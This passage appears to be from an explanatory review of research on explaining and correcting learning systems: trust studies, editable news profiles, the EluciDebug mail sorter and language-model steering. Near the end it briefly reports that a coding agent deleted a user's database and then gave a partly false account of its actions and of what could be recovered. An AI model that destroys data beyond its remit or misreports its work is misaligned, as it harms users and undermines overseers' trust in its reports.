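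But the explanations people ask for may not have the effect they expect. Testing whether explanations reduce mistrust would require comparing users of an assistant that explains itself with users of the same assistant without explanations, and the CALO interviews included no such comparison. The participants also worked at an institute that was developing the system, and they knew in advance that the interviewers would ask about trust, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

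It is also unclear whether giving users the source information they asked for would help them. Suppose CALO reports that a laptop quote came from a well-known supplier, so the user stops checking, but the quote is for the wrong model. The source is reliable and the explanation is faithful, yet the user accepts a mistake that checking would have caught. Measuring success only by rising trust would not detect this loss of appropriate reliance.

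### Trust during a single task

Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, made the missing comparison using a different assistant. They also criticized researchers for usually measuring trust only once, at the end of a task, because a learning assistant changes as people use it and their trust may change too.

The 15 participants were postgraduate students and non-academic staff from various university departments. Each labelled the segments of an interview transcript by topic, a common job in social research, with the help of a program called AutoCoder. One group saw explanations of the program's labels, based on words, combinations of words and punctuation in the segment, while the other group saw none.

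The participants labelled three segments by hand and then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with the statement that they trusted AutoCoder to help with the rest. AutoCoder then labelled the remaining segments. The participants accepted or corrected its labels and rated their trust again at regular intervals and at the end. They also said aloud what they were doing and what they thought the program was doing. The session took about 60 to 90 minutes.

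In the group with explanations, trust began low, peaked around the middle and then returned to its starting level. In the group without explanations, it also began low, but then fell. When giving reasons for their ratings, people who saw explanations mostly talked about how well AutoCoder was doing. One man thought it was "really, really getting there" at the peak, but lost confidence when it began to make mistakes and decided he had been "a bit optimistic". People without explanations complained that they could not follow it. One said, "I just don't understand why it's making the decisions it's making".

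This fits what CALO's users had said about opaqueness. The explanations seem to have dealt with that complaint, and their readers then judged the program by its results. Those readers did not end up trusting it more than they had at the start, so "addressing a concern" about trust may be quite different from raising trust.

The evidence for the two patterns is weak, however. Holliday and colleagues plot the ratings of only two people from each group. They call these four representative, but chose them because their spoken comments were the most informative. Across all 15 participants, explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall trust. Holliday and colleagues argue that a single rating at the end would have missed the two patterns. Repeated ratings are better suited to an assistant that learns, but with so few people, the patterns might have differed by chance.

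Holliday and colleagues also do not report how accurate AutoCoder was at each stage. If its labels got worse in the second half, the participants with explanations were right to lower their ratings, and the explanations may have helped them notice. If its accuracy stayed the same, a few memorable mistakes may have led them to underrate a program that was still useful.

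## Editable interest profiles in the news recommender YourNews

CALO's users wanted to see the information behind its results, but that alone would not have let them correct it. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that users should be able to do both. She called a program "scrutable" if its users could find out why it behaved as it did by examining its model of them and how it used that model. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency*, an article on an office system that adapts to its user, quotes Kay and colleagues' description of scrutability as "a foundation for user control over personalization".

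### Kay's tutoring programs

In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, Kay describes a way to store each belief about a user with its sources and the program's interpretation of each source. A student who disagrees with the belief that she "already knows UNIX" could then find out whether it came from a test or from her own answer to a question.

In *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, Czarkowski and Kay say they wanted teaching programs to work like this because students should control information about themselves, and a program that decides what to teach should be able to explain its decisions. They also hoped that students would learn more.

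Czarkowski and Kay's first program, Tutor, had 113 registered students in a field trial. Of these, 29% explored how it adapted its lessons, and 27% of that group, or about nine people, checked what it had included or left out. Some students never realised they could change the lessons by changing their profile. Users testing a second version could not work out how it adapted to them or how to control it, so Czarkowski and Kay redesigned the explanations.

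The third version, Tutor3, built its profile entirely from the student's answers to a short list of questions, such as whether the student wanted to learn the material or revise it. Each adapted page had a link at the bottom, "How was this page adapted to you?", to a list of the answers that had affected the page. From there, students could open a copy of the page with the included passages in green and the excluded ones in red.

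Five people tried Tutor3 while playing an invented student called Fred. All of them understood that the profile controlled the lessons, and four managed to change it, but the fifth couldn't find it. The explanations were harder to reach. Three people needed help to find the link, and a fourth saw the explanation only because a browser fault had already opened it. Czarkowski and Kay concluded that supporting scrutability is "quite difficult".

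The test had five participants, so it could identify obstacles but not show how common they are. It also made editing easy, because the worksheet told participants what Fred wanted, while people editing a profile of their own interests have to decide which changes would help.

### From articles read to keywords

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues tested whether people can make such decisions well. Their website, YourNews, collected articles from 62 news feeds, sorted them into eight topics and learned what each user liked to read.

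YourNews weighted each word in every article using TF-IDF, a standard method. In its usual form, the weight is *f* × log(*N*/*n*), where *f* is how often the word occurs in the article, *N* is the number of articles in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. "Spinach" gets a high weight in an article that mentions it repeatedly if few other articles mention it, while "today" gets a low weight because most articles contain it.

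YourNews combined the words of the articles a user opened on a topic into an interest profile, keeping the 100 words with the highest weights. It scored each new article by its cosine similarity to the profile, a measure chatbots also use to retrieve memory entries, and put the closest matches at the top of a recommended list. It lowered the scores of older articles, halving them after about a week.

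The editable version showed the profile beside the news, with more heavily weighted keywords in larger type. Users could click a keyword to delete it, which crossed it out, and click again to restore it. They could also type in their own keywords. Resting the cursor on a headline showed the article's most important words, which helped users predict what an edit would do. YourNews reordered the list immediately after every edit.

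### Editable profiles against fixed ones

Ten graduate students in information science played analysts who had to collect news for a report. One topic was school security, after several shootings in the United States, and the other was food contamination, after an outbreak of *E. coli*. Each student researched one topic with the editable version and the other with a version that learned in the same way but hid the profile. They had 15 minutes per topic in each of two sessions. They worked with the news available on 6 October 2006 in the first session and the news available on 15 October in the second.

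Ahn and colleagues expected the editable version to do better. To check, they had people judge the relevance of all 456 articles that any participant had seen in a list, and calculated precision, the share of the top 10 or 20 recommendations that were relevant. In the second session, the fixed version's average precision was above 0.9. The editable version did significantly worse, averaging about 0.71 for the top 20.

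The participants' reports were also worse when they could edit their profiles. Of the articles they selected, 75% were relevant with the editable version, compared with 87% with the fixed one. Their reports covered 60% of the main events on food contamination instead of 75%, and 71% of those on school security instead of 78%.

The results for individual participants suggest that the edits were responsible:

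| Topic | Keywords added | Keywords deleted | Precision of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 0.610 |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 0.516 |
| School security | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| School security | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| School security | 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| School security | 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
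| School security | 1 | 15 | 0.304 |

People who edited more generally got worse recommendations. A straight line relating the number of edits to precision accounted for 94% of the variation in the school security group, but only 16% in the other group. The fit was best when Ahn and colleagues counted each deletion as four additions, which they took as some evidence that deletions did about four times as much harm as additions. That figure is weakly supported because they chose it to fit the data, each line has only five points, and one participant made 15 of the 29 deletions.

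The participants did not seem to notice the damage. They rated their experience with the editable version at 3.9 out of 5 and with the fixed version at 3.4, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Their confidence that the system could find useful information was 3.75 for both versions. Only their enthusiasm for adding keywords clearly fell, from 4.1 after the first session to 2.9 after the second.

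### How one deletion can hide several good articles

Suppose Ana is following the *E. coli* outbreak, and her profile contains "spinach" with a weight of 5, "farm" with 3, "recall" with 2 and "death" with 1. In this simplified example, each new article has two equally important keywords, and its score is the sum of their weights in her profile. The cosine measure would rank these articles in the same order.

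| Article | Keywords | Score before | Score without "spinach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops recall more spinach | spinach, recall | 7 | 2 |
| Second death linked to spinach | spinach, death | 6 | 1 |
| Spinach illness reaches Ohio | spinach, Ohio | 5 | 0 |
| Farm workers offered flu vaccine | farm, vaccine | 3 | 3 |

Ana has read enough about spinach and wants to know what else is happening, so she deletes the word. The three articles about the outbreak lose most or all of their score, because "spinach" was the main evidence that each would interest her. The article about flu vaccine is now at the top.

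If she had added "lettuce" instead, articles about lettuce would have moved up, and the spinach articles would have kept their scores. Adding a word can still do harm by bringing in irrelevant articles, but deleting one removes evidence the program had gathered from everything she had read. She can see from the word's size on the screen that it matters, but not how many good articles depend on it.

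### How far the result extends

A similar motive may explain some of the real deletions. YourNews was poor at recognising repeated news, and participants complained that it kept putting stories they already knew at the top. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some participants edited their profiles to push these stories down. Such edits would lower precision even when they worked, because a relevant article scored the same whether or not the participant had read it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the reports made with the editable version also covered fewer events.

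Poor recommendations may also have prompted the edits, since people who see bad recommendations have more reason to edit. The participant with 15 deletions already had poor recommendations at the start of the second session. Precision then fell further despite the later edits.

The result is more surprising because participants could see the effects of their edits. In an earlier study of news filtering, Annika Waern (2004) found that users improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones. Her users saw the results only when the next batch of news arrived. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate reordering to prevent this damage, but it did not. They suspect that participants couldn't tell a good list from a bad one. Visible effects and undo, which the later mail sorter EluciDebug also offered, help only if users can recognise that an edit has made the results worse.

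The study covers short searches on assigned topics by people with no particular interest in them. Someone who has followed a subject for years might choose keywords better. Editing keywords can sometimes help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin (1996) in which people searched 15% better when they could see and change the words a program added to their query. But a query only has to work for one search, while a profile has to work for many articles the user hasn't seen yet. In *NewsMe*, a study of a related news system, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also concluded that users should edit their profiles with caution.

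### What giving corrections does to trust

YourNews participants stayed confident in a system that their edits had probably made worse. Correcting a program might instead make people underrate it. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of any change in the program's accuracy.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, did this with a fake face detector. They prepared 90 images by hand, some with boxes drawn around faces, and told 153 participants that an AI system had drawn the boxes. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, such as a box around an object or a face without a box. Over three rounds, the mistakes became less frequent for some participants, stayed constant for others and became more frequent for the rest.

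In half of the conditions, participants had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second pause after each round for the supposed update. The other participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

People who corrected the system trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when it appeared to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected improvement to raise trust. They suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember. The effects were modest, and the experiment could not show how much was due to the work of making corrections and how much to the belief that the system was learning.

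In the first of three new experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two. They kept accuracy at 80% in every round and varied both whether participants corrected the boxes and whether participants believed the system was updating. They reused data from 2020 for two of the four groups, for a total of 107 people.

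Whether participants believed in the updates made no significant difference. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but this difference just missed statistical significance, and their trust did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless state in their summary that corrections lowered both perceived accuracy and trust. The 2020 experiment supports that claim much better than this one.

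The other two experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback. A second corrected the program's decisions and rated the relevance of the highlighted words, and a third could also replace those words with their own. The program was again right 80% of the time in each round and never used the feedback.

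Neither experiment found that feedback significantly affected trust or estimated accuracy. The first had 144 participants recruited online. The second had 94 computer science students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had caused the result. In both, participants in all groups thought the program had become more accurate, although its accuracy had not changed. In the face experiment, participants had thought that a system whose accuracy also stayed constant was getting worse.

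Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective each task is. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting a wrong box draws attention to an obvious failure. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program their own judgment. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary subjectivity within an experiment. The text program also explained its decisions and the face detector did not, which alone might account for the result.

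Editing a news profile is more like choosing the words than fixing the boxes, because whether "spinach" belongs in Ana's profile is partly a matter of taste. If that comparison holds, editing may not make her distrust the recommender, but she may think it is improving when it isn't. None of the corrections in the experiments changed anything, so the results can't show what would happen if Ana's corrections worked. Participants also had to give feedback, whereas Ana would probably edit only when something annoyed her.

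### Profiles in plain language

A keyword such as "farm" does not show whether Ana cares about food safety or agricultural wages. Language models can describe her interest in a phrase or a paragraph, which should be easier for her to judge. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform, in which over 80% said that a model's label was a very or extremely close summary of a group of videos they had watched. Typical mistakes included missing a main interest, inferring one from sporadic viewing and keeping an outdated one.

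A profile that seems accurate to its user does not guarantee good recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well listeners thought a profile represented them and how good its recommendations were.

The effect of an edit also depends on how much the recommender relies on the text. In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024) had a language model summarise each user's taste in films or books in about 200 words. Their system turns the summary into one list of numbers, *s*, and the user's past ratings into another, *r*, and makes recommendations from the mixture α*s* + (1 − α)*r*. Only the summary counts when α is 1, and editing it has no effect when α is 0. Relying more on the text gives users more control, but Penaloza and colleagues found that summaries generally leave out information that the ratings contain.

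They tested the system with edits made by a language model, such as swapping a user's favourite and least favourite genres, and the recommendations changed as intended. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) simulated a wider range of edits to film profiles. They asked for more or less of 94 topics, made up of 19 genres and 75 subjects of content warnings, such as a dog dying. For each edit, the recommender ranked 50 films that matched the topic and 50 that did not.

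The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a randomly chosen non-matching one. When a language model scored the films, asking for more of a topic raised this chance by about 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. The edits usually shifted the rankings in the right direction, but a user might hardly notice the difference. They worked much better when the film descriptions stated whether the topic applied, so part of the problem was that the model didn't know which films contained a given topic, such as a dying dog.

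A faster method, which compares the embeddings of the profile and the film descriptions, mishandled requests for less of a topic. On average, such requests made films on that topic 4.7 points more likely to be recommended, not less. Even a clear statement that the user does not want mystery films tends to bring the profile closer to the descriptions of those films, because both texts mention mysteries.

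Zhou and colleagues also checked whether edits disrupted the rest of a user's recommendations. They took the film each user had watched next and compared its position, before and after the edit, among the 50 films that the edit should have affected equally. It moved by less than four places on average, which suggests that side effects were small. But users had chosen these films before any edit, so this test can't show whether the new recommendations suited someone whose interests had changed.

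Instagram users can see and edit a list of their interests in plain language. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta built for this. The list is a memory summary, since it shows only a ranked selection of the interests the system uses. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, at 41%, was that the user had watched such videos without being personally interested in them. Another 29% of the rejected interests had been temporary, like Ana's need for an aisle seat.

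The system stores users' additions and removals separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so later viewing can't silently undo a correction. It also looks for new videos that match an added interest, because reordering the existing candidates would achieve little if none of them matched. On average, 79.6% of added interests produced at least one matching video the same day. Some would have done so anyway, but in a randomised comparison, the parts of the system that act on additions raised same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often with a further filter that also demoted similar videos than with the standard filter.

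It is less clear whether users liked the results. They gave a like to 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. People may add interests they would like to have, such as painting, and still spend longer on the videos they usually watch. Guo and colleagues randomised how the system carried out edits, not whether people could make them, so their figures show that edits change the feed but don't establish that the feed gets better.

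## EluciDebug, a mail sorter corrected through its own explanations

YourNews showed users the keywords it relied on, but users could not tell how much each keyword contributed to a good list. Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and their colleagues at Oregon State University thought that people would make better corrections if a program explained how it reached a prediction and let them change the explanation. They called this explanatory debugging, because the program and its user fix mistakes by exchanging explanations. They also argued that only the person whose habits a program has learned can judge whether it learned them correctly. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, complained that a spam filter lets users mark a decision as wrong but not explain why.

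The group later built the idea into EluciDebug, a prototype mail program that sorts messages into folders. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to her sports folder if it mentions hockey and to her project folder if it concerns their work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, an ordinary program cannot determine whether she did it because of the hockey or because of Bob. If the program shows her the words it uses, she can tell it that "hockey" matters, without waiting weeks for more examples.

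### Too many words to choose from

The group's earlier prototypes had mixed results. In the 2010 study, 74 people labelled segments of transcripts with AutoCoder, which Holliday and colleagues later used in their study of trust. Participants could delete one of the program's reasons or highlight words to add their own. Kulesza and colleagues built four versions and tested whether these corrections improved the program's accuracy more than changing the labels alone.

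The only version that passed added pie charts of the program's confidence and a display comparing how often the user and the program had applied each label. Accuracy rose by 18% on average, but the change for individual participants ranged from −33% to 204%. In the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good. One of those three had everything in the successful version plus more detail about the program's rules, which may have confused people. One participant said the pie charts helped when he or she was undecided, so the program may have been learning from its own guesses.

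Before AutoCoder, the group had built a mail sorter with a draggable bar for each of the roughly 6,000 words in its mail. They first reported on it in 2009. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail a test in which 22 students without a computer science background worked in pairs. The students could ask why a message would not go to a particular folder, and the program showed how important each word was to that folder and to the one it had chosen.

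The students had little trouble understanding the bars, but they often did not know which ones to move. Each pair ran into an average of 29 obstacles in 40 minutes, and 40% of these involved choosing the right words or messages to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and rejected each because it could just as easily appear in mail for another folder. When students asked for information, they most often wanted to know which words to adjust and by how much.

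Another 28% of the obstacles involved side effects. If a pair worked on one folder at a time, that folder soon held the most mail, and the program began sending dozens of unrelated messages there. AutoCoder's display of label counts was a later attempt to warn users about this problem.

### Seven principles and their conflicts

The 2015 paper sets out seven principles for explanatory debugging. Three concern the explanation:

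- **Be sound:** everything the explanation says about the program is true. This is close to being faithful.
- **Be complete:** the explanation leaves out nothing important.
- **Don't overwhelm:** users can still follow it and want to read it.

The other four concern the correction:

- **Be actionable:** users can correct the program by changing the explanation.
- **Be reversible:** users can undo any change.
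- **Always honour feedback:** the program does what the user told it.
- **Show small changes:** users can see what each correction did, even if it did little.

The first three draw on an experiment about how much explanation is enough. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people with no computer science background song recommendations with paper sheets explaining each choice. The recommender found the 15 listeners, out of 200,000, whose taste in artists was closest to the participant's. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, while others saw one simplified tree or a single test that roughly imitated all 100. The sheets also varied in how much of the process they covered.

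Participants who received the soundest and most complete sheets earned three of the four highest scores for understanding, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the most detailed sheets to overload people. Sheets that showed the real trees but left out much of the process led to some of the lowest scores, perhaps because the trees took up most of the readers' attention. Complete sheets with the single-test imitation seemed most worth reading, but their readers trusted them least. One reader could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the program's explanations.

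Each version had only four or five readers, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. But all 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used. So readers may not realise that an explanation is complete.

It is hard to explain a program completely without overwhelming the user. An explanation that shows only ten of the 10,000 words a program uses is incomplete, and one that presents a neural network as a simple decision tree is unsound. EluciDebug avoids this problem by simplifying the program instead of the explanation. It starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders in its training messages, so the complete list fits easily on the screen. The group's tests had found that using up to 50 words made the program no more accurate.

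Following a user's feedback can make a mail sorter less accurate. An earlier system from the group averaged the user's word weights with its own, and Kulesza and colleagues report that users found this frustrating because the program seemed to disobey them. EluciDebug applies users' corrections even when they are harmful. Users can undo as many changes as they like. An arrow marks each rise or fall in confidence, and a grey background marks each message that has just changed folder, but users still have to judge whether the new folder is right.

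EluciDebug's explanations also do not quite serve as its controls. When a user selects a message, the program shows the words in it that influenced the prediction, with larger type for those that favoured one folder more strongly. Users have to edit the words in a separate panel that lists every word the program knows, because the explanation of one message includes only the words in that message.

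### How the program weighs words

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a standard method for sorting text. It calculates the probability that a message *d* belongs in a folder *c*:

Pr(*c* | *d*) = Pr(*c*) × Pr(*d* | *c*) / Pr(*d*)

Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of all the filed messages. To get Pr(*d* | *c*), the program multiplies together the probability of each word in the message, given the folder, counting a repeated word each time it appears. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent. Pr(*d*) is the same for every folder, so it does not affect which folder the program chooses.

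The probability of a word *w* in folder *c* is:

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of *p* and *F* over all words)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages, and *p* is a number of virtual occurrences, usually 1. Without *p*, a word that had never appeared in a folder would have a probability of zero and rule that folder out on its own.

Suppose Ana has two folders of equal size, Finance and Travel, and the program uses only three words. Each folder contains seven real occurrences of these words and three virtual ones, for a total of ten.

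| Word | Times in Finance | Probability in Finance | Times in Travel | Probability in Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| flight | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| hotel | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |

An airline sends Ana a message that contains the words "invoice" and "flight" once each. Finance scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and Travel scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The program therefore picks Finance, with a confidence of 0.14/0.24, or 58%, but Ana wants the message in Travel.

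### What happens when Ana drags a bar

In EluciDebug's word panel, each word has one bar per folder, and dragging a bar upwards adds virtual occurrences. Ana might start by raising the Travel bar for "flight". If this adds ten virtual occurrences, the word's probability in Travel rises to 15/20, or 0.75. But the probabilities in a folder add up to 1, so "invoice" falls to 2/20, or 0.1. Travel's score drops from 0.10 to 0.075, and the program becomes more confident in the wrong folder.

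She undoes this and raises the Travel bar for "invoice" by the same amount. In Travel, "invoice" now has a probability of 12/20, or 0.6, and "flight" has 5/20, or 0.25. Travel scores 0.15, more than Finance's 0.14, so the message moves to Travel. An invoice that does not mention a flight stays in Finance, because Finance's 0.7 for "invoice" is still higher than Travel's 0.6.

If Ana had dragged that bar twice as far, both messages would have ended up in the wrong place. The probability of "invoice" in Travel would be 22/30, or about 0.73, which is enough to move ordinary invoices there. The probability of "flight" would fall to 5/30, lowering Travel's score for the airline's message to 0.12 and sending that message back to Finance. A list of only three words exaggerates these effects, but they show why users need to see the result of each small change.

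Folder size can also cancel her correction. If Finance held 12 messages and Travel 8, with the same word probabilities, the program would multiply their scores by 0.6 and 0.4. Finance would again score higher, 0.084 to 0.06.

In ordinary naive Bayes, the virtual occurrences would gradually lose influence as real mail accumulated. EluciDebug increases them in proportion to the real mail, so Ana's correction keeps its strength. The disadvantage is that an outdated correction also keeps its strength, like the note about her aisle seat.

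### Thirty minutes with hockey and baseball

For the 2015 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The messages came from two internet discussion groups, one on hockey and one on baseball, which share words such as "player" and "team". The program started with five messages in each folder and another 1,185 not yet in a folder. Participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

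Forty participants used EluciDebug with all its features. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or the word panel and could correct it only by filing messages. Both groups received a tutorial on how to operate the program, but it did not cover how the program made its predictions.

The control group filed 182 messages on average, and one participant said, "That was a long 30 minutes." The EluciDebug group filed only 47 on average and mostly edited the program's words instead. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They removed 7.4 of the program's ten original words.

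Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of a folder's messages that the program finds. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect program scores 1. The EluciDebug group's programs averaged 0.85 and the control group's 0.77. Each action by an EluciDebug user improved the score about twice as much as an action by a control user. EluciDebug users also rated their program as more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3, and showed no sign of finding the task more demanding.

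Editing words helped here, although it had done damage in YourNews. One likely reason is that the program had learned from only ten messages, so it had few good predictions to spoil, much like the poor news profiles that Waern's users improved. The topics were also easier, since most people know which words belong to hockey, whereas the YourNews participants had to guess which keywords would find useful articles they had not yet seen.

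### When filing more messages works better

The comparison gave EluciDebug one advantage, because the control group's program could use only ten words at a time, although it chose them again after each message the participant filed. EluciDebug users ended up with about 36 words on average. Many ordinary text classifiers use all the words in their training messages.

Kulesza and colleagues therefore recalculated the results after the experiment, using every word in the messages each participant had filed. The control group now had a higher average F1 than the EluciDebug group, 0.94 compared with 0.87, because its participants had filed almost four times as many messages. After the same number of corrections, the control group never did better than the EluciDebug group.

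This recalculation used only the messages the EluciDebug users had filed, not their changes to words, so it cannot show how well a program would do if it used all the words and followed the users' edits. But it suggests that someone with plenty of messages that are easy to sort should sort them rather than edit words. Editing words seems more useful for a new folder or for a topic, such as Alice's hockey pool, that may be over before enough mail arrives.

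The word panel may even have discouraged people from filing messages, which is also a useful way to correct the system. Three people in the EluciDebug group filed none, while everyone in the control group filed at least 56. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that systems offering both methods may need to remind users that filing is useful.

Later evidence on editing words is less encouraging. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people choosing which features a program should use to judge the sentiment of a text. In experiments and simulations, these choices did not improve the program on average and could make it worse on new texts, because people fitted it too closely to the examples in front of them. Ana could make the same mistake by adjusting "invoice" until one message from an airline lands in the right folder.

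### What the users understood

After the 30 minutes, participants took a test of their mental models. They saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and had to imagine that the program had learned only from these. They then predicted where it would file 12 new messages and explained why. A researcher graded only the explanations, without knowing which group each participant was in.

The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24 on average and the control group 10.4. Both groups did well when an obvious word determined the result. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious connection to a topic, which influenced the program only because they happened to occur in its training messages. On these questions, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8.

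But the EluciDebug group, and not the control group, had a list of the program's important words in front of them during the test. Their scores therefore reflect both what they had learned from using the program and how well they could reason with an explanation at hand. Reasoning with an explanation may matter more in practice, since Ana could always open the word panel, but having the list makes the gain in understanding look larger than it would on a test from memory.

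Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong. The control group averaged 0.6 out of 8, and the EluciDebug group averaged 1.8, even though EluciDebug's explanation of each prediction included a chart of folder sizes. Its users missed half the logic of a sound and complete explanation, so someone in Ana's position might keep dragging the bar for "invoice" when the real problem is that Finance holds more mail.

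Participants who understood the program better also tended to end up with a more accurate one, but the correlation was only 0.28. Differences in understanding therefore account for about 8% of the variation in participants' accuracy ranks. The calculation also combines the two groups, and the EluciDebug group did better on both measures, so part of the correlation could come from having a better tool rather than from understanding the program.

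The group's music study separates the two better because all its participants had the same controls. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Users could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid certain terms. Everyone learned how to operate AuPair, but about half also had a 15-minute lesson on how it chose music. The lesson covered TF-IDF, the word weighting that YourNews also used. A user who understood it could work out that "Merseybeat" would steer a station more precisely than "oldies".

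The group that received extra teaching did significantly better on questions about how to steer the recommender, both immediately and five days later. The other group did not catch up by using AuPair, but their confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the taught group's.

Even so, the taught group was not significantly more satisfied with the music, and people's understanding at the end did not predict their satisfaction. Those whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say their effort was worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in those answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed statistical significance.

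In the 2015 paper, Kulesza and colleagues say the music study found a correlation between the quality of users' mental models and their ability to control the system. This overstates the results. The correlation involved how much users' understanding improved, not its final level, and the study relied on users' own opinions of their stations because music has no correct answers. AuPair's small music library may also have hidden some of the benefit of better understanding, since it could not play artists it did not have.

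The teaching had a clearer benefit for people's confidence. Of the 30 people who received it, 22 became more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of the other 32. Those who were taught also did not report finding AuPair more mentally demanding than the others did. The worry that explanations will put people off seems exaggerated, at least for a short lesson.

### Models without a short list of words

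EluciDebug's bars work because each one changes a number that the program uses directly. A large neural network has no comparable list, and Kulesza and colleagues did not settle how well their approach would suit other kinds of model.

*LIMEADE* (2020) explains one prediction with a weighted list of understandable features, which usually differ from those the model actually uses. When the user corrects the list, the system creates artificial training examples that reflect the correction and retrains the model on them. The explanation is still actionable, but it is less sound than EluciDebug's because it only approximates the model. Retraining may also fail to produce the change the user wanted.

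Developers can instead design the model to make its predictions from a list of concepts that people recognise. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies this to image classifiers, and users mark the concepts that should not affect the result. Like EluciDebug, this approach changes the model to make it explainable.

More direct control over a model may still not help. In a study of image recognition, people could choose which parts of a picture the model should focus on and watch its prediction change, but this did not always make the human-AI team more accurate (*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy*, 2024).

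For language models, the closest equivalent to EluciDebug's bars may be a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into features that people can often describe. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) explains the method. The model represents each piece of text at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, *h*. The autoencoder approximates *h* as a sum of feature directions, using only a few for any one piece of text. To strengthen a feature with direction *d*, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*d* and let the model continue. The number α controls how much the feature is strengthened, much as the height of a bar controls a word's weight in EluciDebug.

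But a feature people can understand may not be a useful control. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that understandable features differ in how effectively they steer a model. Researchers also disagree about whether sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can, but they did not on an earlier benchmark, AxBench.

Even if the steering worked perfectly, users would still have to choose which features to adjust. The students who tested the mail sorter already had trouble choosing among 6,000 words, and researchers have extracted millions of features from a single language model. A shorter list would be easier to use, but it would leave out features that might have influenced the answer.

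Text memories avoid part of this difficulty because their entries are short and readable. An assistant could also offer unlimited undo and show Ana how a new wording would alter her next booking. It would be harder to guarantee that her correction has an effect. In naive Bayes, anyone can calculate the effect of ten extra virtual occurrences, but no formula gives the effect of "prefers the window" on a language model that also reads the rest of its context.

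## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

No formula shows why a language model did something, so people usually ask it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, did this in July 2025 after a coding agent made by Replit deleted his database. The agent gave him a detailed but partly false account of what it had done and what he could recover.

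### What the Replit agent got wrong

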